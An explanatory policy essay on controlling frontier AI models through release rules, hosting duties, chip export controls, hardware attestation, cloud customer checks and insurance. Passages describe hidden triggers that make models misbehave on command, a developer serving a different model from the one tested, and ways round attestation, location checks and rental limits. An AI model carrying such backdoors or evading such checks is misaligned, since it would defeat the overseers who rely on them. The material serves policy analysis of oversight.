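The same safety evidence can justify offering models through an API but not publishing their weights. If the models run on their developers' servers, officials may be able to withdraw a dangerous one before the disaster. If they succeed four times out of five, the expected cost of releasing all 100 models is $4 billion, and release is the better choice. If the developers publish the weights, nobody can withdraw the models, the expected cost is $20 billion, and holding them back is better.

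The tests would have to cover the model as an attacker might alter it, and be run without external filters that a user can switch off. They would also have to allow for future methods, since someone may still be using the file in five years. Nobody can test for methods that don't exist yet, so the regulator would have to demand a margin of safety and guess how large it should be.

A law requiring safety evidence before deployment binds only developers in its jurisdiction. China's filing rules don't clearly cover weights published abroad, and American approval rules can't stop a developer in Hangzhou from uploading a model. Outlook India reports that the Chinese government is considering limits on overseas access to the country's leading models. If it adopted them, far fewer frontier developers would be free to publish whatever they liked, although China's reasons might have little to do with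 safety.

### Duties for hosting sites

A legislature could also require sites like Hugging Face to refuse a very large model until its developer shows an accepted safety report. Few organisations upload trillion-parameter models, so staff could check each one by hand. The developer could still publish the model on its own website or through a file-sharing network, but a company that wants customers has good reason to stay on a well-known site.

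The duty would be much harder to apply to altered versions. A site can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, a short number computed from the file, but changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint. Researchers have developed ways to trace a model's ancestry from its weights, but Casper and colleagues report that hosting platforms already struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules. Testing every altered version for safety would also take a lot of computing power.

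European law relies mostly on removal after a complaint. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting site can become liable if it leaves illegal content up once it knows about it, but it has no general duty to search for such content. Although a determined attacker needs only one surviving copy of a model, removing it from a popular site makes it harder to find, which can reduce casual misuse. For example, altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and fewer people will use such models if finding one takes effort.

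### Bans on use and the China FIREWALL Act

A government that can't prevent a model's publication can still restrict its use within its jurisdiction. The China FIREWALL Act of 2026 (H.R. 10670) would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from US government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a Republican, introduced it on 1 October, and it went to the House Oversight Committee, according to MeriTalk. The No Adversarial AI Act, proposed in June 2025, was also meant to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies, according to The Independent's *Bipartisan bill seeks to ban Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025).

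A report by the congressional investigators who alleged distillation recommends removing Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The Trump administration has discussed a milder measure that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security said the administration may worry that stronger action would harm start-ups that rely on these models.

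A ban by nationality is a crude substitute for safety evidence, because it would exclude a Chinese model with excellent test results and admit an American one with none. Its supporters can answer that tests can't reliably find a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave on command, so an agency has to consider whether it trusts the developer. Such a ban is reasonable for a defence ministry but much less convincing for a parks department that wants to summarise visitors' comments.

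The ban would also be difficult to apply to models derived from Chinese ones. Software plainly relies on Kimi if it runs Kimi, and probably if it runs a fine-tuned version. It is less clear whether software relies on a Chinese model if it runs an American company's model that was trained in small part on the Chinese model's answers. Suppliers may not know either. Chae and colleagues found that model cards rarely disclose such influences in any standard way.

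An agency could instead require evidence about the version it plans to run, whatever its origin. A hospital regulator or a bank supervisor could do the same. The buyer would then have test results for the altered model and its accompanying tools, and could refuse to install it if the results were poor. Each organisation would again need safety evidence before using the model, even though the weights were already public.

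None of these rules on use would stop someone who wants to attack a power grid. A procurement ban protects an agency from relying on a bad model, but it doesn't affect an attacker who sells nothing to the government. The attacker would still need somewhere to run a trillion-parameter model.

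## Chip makers, cloud providers and insurers as checkpoints

Governments enforce many financial rules through private firms, which refuse service to those who don't comply. Banks turn away customers who won't say where their money came from, and from July 2028 American exchanges will have to refuse stablecoins from unapproved issuers. AI has fewer firms in this position. Chip makers sell the hardware that large models run on, cloud providers rent it out, and insurers decide which risks a business can pass on to them.

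Chips are the most promising place to start because nobody can copy one in minutes. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the vast majority of Nvidia's chips. A government that controls the sale of advanced chips can limit who runs a very large model, even after the model's weights are public.

### Matching the running model to the tested one

Safety evidence is of little use if the developer tests one model and serves another. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) pointed out that outsiders could not be sure a developer with a safe model was actually serving it.

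A hash, or digital fingerprint of a file, solves part of this problem. A common kind is 256 bits long, whether the file holds a photograph or a trillion parameters. The same file always produces the same hash. Changing a single parameter changes about half of the hash's bits, and the chance that a different file has the same hash by coincidence is about 1 in 10^77. An evaluator could therefore put the hash of the tested weights in the safety report, much as a coffee inspector writes down the container number.

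A customer who never receives the weights can't compute their hash, and a dishonest developer could simply quote the right one. Hardware attestation addresses this by having a chip sign the statement, where a stablecoin issuer would use an accountant. Some processors, including Nvidia's H100, can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's operator normally can't read or alter. A check could work like this:

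1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and gives inspectors a way to recognise its signature.
2. An inspector sends the machine a new random number, so that the operator can't replay an old answer.
3. The hardware measures the program in the sealed area, and that program computes the hash of the weights it has loaded.
4. The chip signs the measurement, the hash and the random number together.
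5. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with the one in the safety report.

According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), attestation can confirm that the expected code is running on genuine hardware with a known firmware version and known security patches.

### What a matching hash leaves unproved

A matching hash shows that the evaluator tested these weights, but not that the tests were good. It also doesn't cover everything that affects a model's behaviour. Astra completed far more exploit-writing tasks with Daybreak Blue access than under its default safeguards, so the signed statement would have to cover the safeguards and tools as well as the weights. Forough and colleagues warn that sealing one component doesn't automatically protect the memory, tools and connections around it, and they found no established framework that covers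 an entire AI agent.

A developer could also pass every check on one group of servers while running a different model on another. An inspector would need a complete list of the developer's chips to rule this out.

The signing keys are another weak point. In October 2025, academic researchers extracted them from up-to-date Intel server processors using less than $1,000 of equipment. They needed physical access to the machine, which a developer has to its own servers. Attestation therefore protects better against a careless developer, or a dishonest customer of a cloud provider, than against a developer determined to cheat on its own servers.

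The same hardware might offer an alternative to publishing weights. The Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security, a start-up, built a demonstration in which a model's owner leases it to a borrower who runs it on their own machines. The weights stay sealed, and the owner can see how much computing the borrower does and switch the model off. A hospital could then keep its records in-house, and the developer could still withdraw the model. The demonstration ran on ordinary Intel processors, which are slow for this work, and its makers said they still had to deal with some hardware attacks.

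### Locating a chip by signal delay

American law restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but smugglers evade it. For example, a shell company in Malaysia might import the chips legally, relabel them, ship them to China and disappear. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a way to detect such smuggling. A trusted "landmark server" at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip sends back a signed reply, and the server times the round trip.

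Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after one millisecond, the signal can have gone at most 150 kilometres each way. Light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of that speed, so the realistic limit is about 100 kilometres.

Suppose a company says that its chips are in Singapore, and a landmark server there gets a reply from them in 3 milliseconds. The chips must be within 450 kilometres of the server, or about 300 if the signal went through fibre. Chips in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds to reply, or 26 through fibre. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't send one faster than light, so he can't make a distant chip look close. A slow reply proves much less, since a congested network would also cause one.

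The method has worked in a demonstration on H100s. It would fail if a smuggler extracted a chip's key and had a computer in Singapore answer in its place. It also can't show who is using a chip. For example, a company in Shenzhen could rent a chip that stays in Singapore.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. It does not specify a method. Chip makers would also have to report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defence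 bill every year for half a century.

Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its software for locating the chips. This makes it hard for Nvidia to argue now that tracking can't be done.

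### The November rule on rented chips

The Commerce Department used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese companies took advantage of this. Senator Maria Cantwell has cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

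The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts such rentals. It requires a licence for sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face future restrictions. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient belongs to an American company.

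The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that in training, so 750 of them would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. They would take just over a year to reach 10^25 operations, the European threshold for systemic risk. A model like the hypothetical Marmot, at 2 × 10^26, would take about 21 years.

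The limit therefore tightly restricts training a frontier model but leaves plenty of room to run one. At eight chips per copy, 750 chips could run more than 90 copies of a model as large as Mistral Large 4, and each copy could serve many users at once.

A court might not uphold the whole rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether the department has the power to impose every part of it. The department earlier supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, but Congress hasn't passed it.

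The same rule formally removed the Biden administration's export control on closed model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The government had never enforced that control. It has in effect decided to control chips and to restrict weights only through special orders like the one against Fable 5.

A licence under the new rule depends on who rents the chips and how many they rent, not on how safe their model is. A legislature could add a safety condition by forbidding large data centres from running a frontier model unless its hash matched the one in an accepted safety report. Neither the rule nor the Chip Security Act, as described in these accounts, includes such a condition.

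### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, was a major buyer of Nvidia chips. US officials suspect that it helped divert some to China. Department of Justice (2026) gives the official timeline:

- In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.
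- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. It had announced no charges against Megaspeed by 17 November 2026.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell them controlled goods and will probably not get one. Nvidia had refused to sell to Megaspeed 17 months earlier.

A supplier can act faster than a government because it doesn't have to prove anything. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that a company can lose its supply of chips without any public notice. This is useful against smugglers but hard on innocent customers. Alibaba denies that its listed subsidiary diverted chips and says it will use every legal avenue to challenge the listing, but a company on a supplier's private list has less to challenge.

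The supplier also has a financial interest in its customers, so a chip maker that has to police its buyers loses revenue when it does the job well. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says the listing will have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's purchases because it omits a clause that would extend it to foreign-made chips. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. The article's view seems stronger for advanced chips, though Megaspeed may still be able to buy weaker ones.

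Neither reading affects the chips Megaspeed already has. Malaysia's trade ministry may have more influence over those, since it said it would advise data centres in the country not to give the listed companies space or services.

Enforcement in this case was discouragingly slow. The government took about two years to list one company, while a large model can be copied in seven minutes. But Megaspeed's chips, unlike a model, could not be copied while officials were deciding.

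### Hardware too common to control

Chip controls can't stop someone from running a model on hardware he already owns. Whether a model fits depends mainly on memory. With the compression used earlier for Mistral Large 4, each billion parameters takes up a little over half a gigabyte:

| Parameters | Size of the file | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 gigabytes | An ordinary laptop |
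| 30 billion | 16 gigabytes | A good gaming computer |
| 120 billion | 63 gigabytes | One data centre chip, or a desktop with a lot of memory |
| 1 trillion | 525 gigabytes | Eight data centre chips, or one server with 768 gigabytes of ordinary memory |

Chip controls already cannot stop people from running AI models with up to about 120 billion parameters, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Millions of people own a machine that can run the smaller models, and a small business can afford one that can run the larger ones.

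Even a trillion-parameter model doesn't strictly need restricted chips. Mistral Large 4 uses about 52 billion parameters for each token, so the computer has to read about 27 gigabytes of weights each time. A server whose memory delivers 400 gigabytes a second could produce at most 15 tokens a second for a single user, which is slow but faster than most people read.

Chip controls therefore limit the scale at which someone can run AI models. A criminal with one server could run a slow hacking agent, but not the 1,200 that OpenAI was running in July 2026. This protection also weakens each year as small models improve. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card match the frontier models of a year or less earlier.

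Training is much easier to control because a new frontier model needs thousands of advanced chips running for months, and their electricity use alone is hard to hide.

### Customer checks at cloud providers

The November rule brings a version of banks' "know your customer" identity checks to data centres. Chip suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including whether a Chinese company directly or indirectly owns them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre won't or can't provide the information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a violation. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers who train or provide models on behalf of a restricted company.

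Suppose a start-up in Jakarta wants to rent 2,000 H100s. The data centre would ask who owns the start-up, who is paying, and who will use the model. If a company in Hangzhou is behind it, the data centre needs a licence. The start-up might instead rent 700 chips from each of three unrelated data centres. Because the rule adds up capacity only across linked data centres, each order would fall below the limit.

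Money launderers similarly split large sums into small deposits. Banks have to report suspicious deposits to a government office, which can connect them. A similar office for computing power could connect the three orders. Splitting a training run across distant sites makes it slower, so this trick is more useful for running a model than for training one.

Cloud providers can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but they can't tell from this which model is running. An operator with deep access to a machine can usually read the weights and data on it. Customers with medical records or trade secrets understandably object to this, and the sealed areas that make attestation possible also block the operator's access. A provider could respect these customers' privacy and still ask for a signed hash of any very large model.

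This checkpoint is weakest for the most important developers. Google designs its own chips, runs its own data centres and builds frontier models, and xAI also has its own data centres. Other developers rent computing power from companies that have invested billions in them. Still, providers sometimes report problems despite their financial interests. Amazon, which sells access to Claude, told the White House about the gap in Fable 5's safeguards.

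### The Financial Action Task Force

Checks in one country achieve little if customers can go to another. Finance has the same problem, and Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, proposes copying its solution, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The G7 countries founded FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering, and Wagman chaired its risk group. She thinks it is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control because private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world.

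Under her proposal, governments would first agree on the risks that worry nearly everyone. Panels of public- and private-sector experts would then judge whether companies and states were controlling those risks. Those that complied would gain trust and access to markets, and the others would face rising costs.

FATF can't fine a country or close a bank. Its power comes mostly from two lists:

1. Experts from other countries examine a state's laws and how well they work.
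2. If they find serious gaps, FATF agrees on a plan with the government and puts the country on its "grey list" until it has carried out the plan.
3. Banks elsewhere look harder at payments to and from the country, or stop handling them.
4. The worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, go on a "black list", and FATF calls on its members to take countermeasures.

In a paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduces capital flows into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP. Pakistan spent four years on the grey list and had to complete 34 tasks before FATF removed it in October 2022.

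An AI version could list countries that let companies release frontier models without safety evidence. Chip makers and cloud providers elsewhere would then apply extra checks to developers from those countries. The United States already does something similar on its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, and threatens them with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips.

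FATF's lists hurt the countries on them because almost every country needs foreign banks, but the United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, depend much less on anyone else's approval. Wagman accepts that an understanding between the two is essential, and wants a wider coalition such as the G20 to add pressure. FATF's examiners also have detailed standards to apply, whereas Wagman would have her panels judge outcomes because technical rules go out of date within months. Measuring outcomes is what AI evaluators find hardest.

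Financial checks also have a mixed record. The United Nations estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 per cent of criminal money. Some banks avoid the work of checking customers by dropping whole groups of them, such as charities in war zones. Cloud providers might likewise find it cheaper to refuse every researcher from a listed country than to check each one.

### Insurance where proof is lacking

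Insurance can pay for harm a deployed model causes, but it can't show that the model is safe. Many countries require drivers to have insurance, and a legislature could require the same of developers before they deploy a frontier model.

The developer worth $10 billion in the earlier example had no financial reason to spend $300 million on a safeguard against a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. If it had to insure the full $100 billion, the insurer would charge at least $1 billion. The premium would fall to almost nothing once the safeguard was in place, so the developer would buy the safeguard.

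An insurer also has a better reason to be strict than an auditor does. Being lenient helps both keep clients, but the insurer has to pay if there is an accident.

The closest precedent is American nuclear power. In the 1950s private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, and companies would not build reactors without protection from larger claims. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of a large reactor must now buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor. With some 95 reactors, this brings the total to about $16 billion. Beyond that the operators owe nothing, and Congress decides how to compensate the victims.

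The largest claims so far, about $71 million, followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so the shared layer has never been used. It still gives each operator a reason to care how its competitors run their plants. The industry set up its own inspection body within a year of the accident.

Legal scholars have proposed insurance requirements for AI developers. Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that developers should carry liability insurance, with the required amount rising with their models' dangerous abilities. Cristian Trout proposed the same year that the government insure developers against the worst events and charge each a compulsory fee based on experts' estimates of the risk, so safer developers would pay less.

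### Insurers that exclude AI

Insurers, however, have been moving to limit their coverage of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

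These exclusions mostly concern businesses that use AI, and insurers mainly worry that many claims could arrive at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their losses are independent, the insurer expects about 10 claims and will almost never see more than 25. If all 10,000 rely on the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the expected loss is still $10 million, but the insurer now has a 0.1 per cent chance of owing $10 billion.

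In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from faulty chatbots. But if a legislature made insurance compulsory while most insurers refused to sell it, the few private firms that sold it would in effect decide which models the public could use. A company that wanted to publish its model's weights would have particular trouble getting insured, because once the weights are public an insurer can't limit its risk by having the model withdrawn.

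### Catastrophes too large to insure

The usual objection that no insurer could pay for an AI catastrophe is correct for the full $100 billion in the example. Partial cover may also fail to change the developer's decision. With $16 billion of insurance, the fair premium would be $160 million, and the developer would still face an expected loss of $100 million on its own $10 billion. The total of $260 million is less than the safeguard costs.

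Weil proposes letting courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. A developer would then pay for some of the uninsurable risk while it could still afford to. This works only if near misses come before the disaster and courts can recognise them.

The developers could also insure each other, as reactor operators do. Only about five developers are at the frontier, but they are far larger than most electricity companies. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in 2026, so five companies of that size could promise $20 billion each. But their shares might collapse after an AI catastrophe, just when the victims needed the money. A law could require developers to hold the money in Treasury bills, though tying up $20 billion would be expensive.

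Trout's plan avoids the limit on private capital because a government can borrow far more than any insurer. Someone still has to estimate the risk. Critics can fairly object that experts can't set a meaningful premium when they disagree about whether the chance of a disaster is 0.1 or 10 per cent, but a regulator deciding whether to allow the release would have to rely on the same experts. The advantage of a fee is that it can reflect a middling estimate, while a release condition requires a yes-or-no decision.

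None of these schemes helps with a catastrophe that leaves nobody to compensate. Money is also a poor remedy for mass deaths, so a government that feared them would still need the power to refuse deployment.
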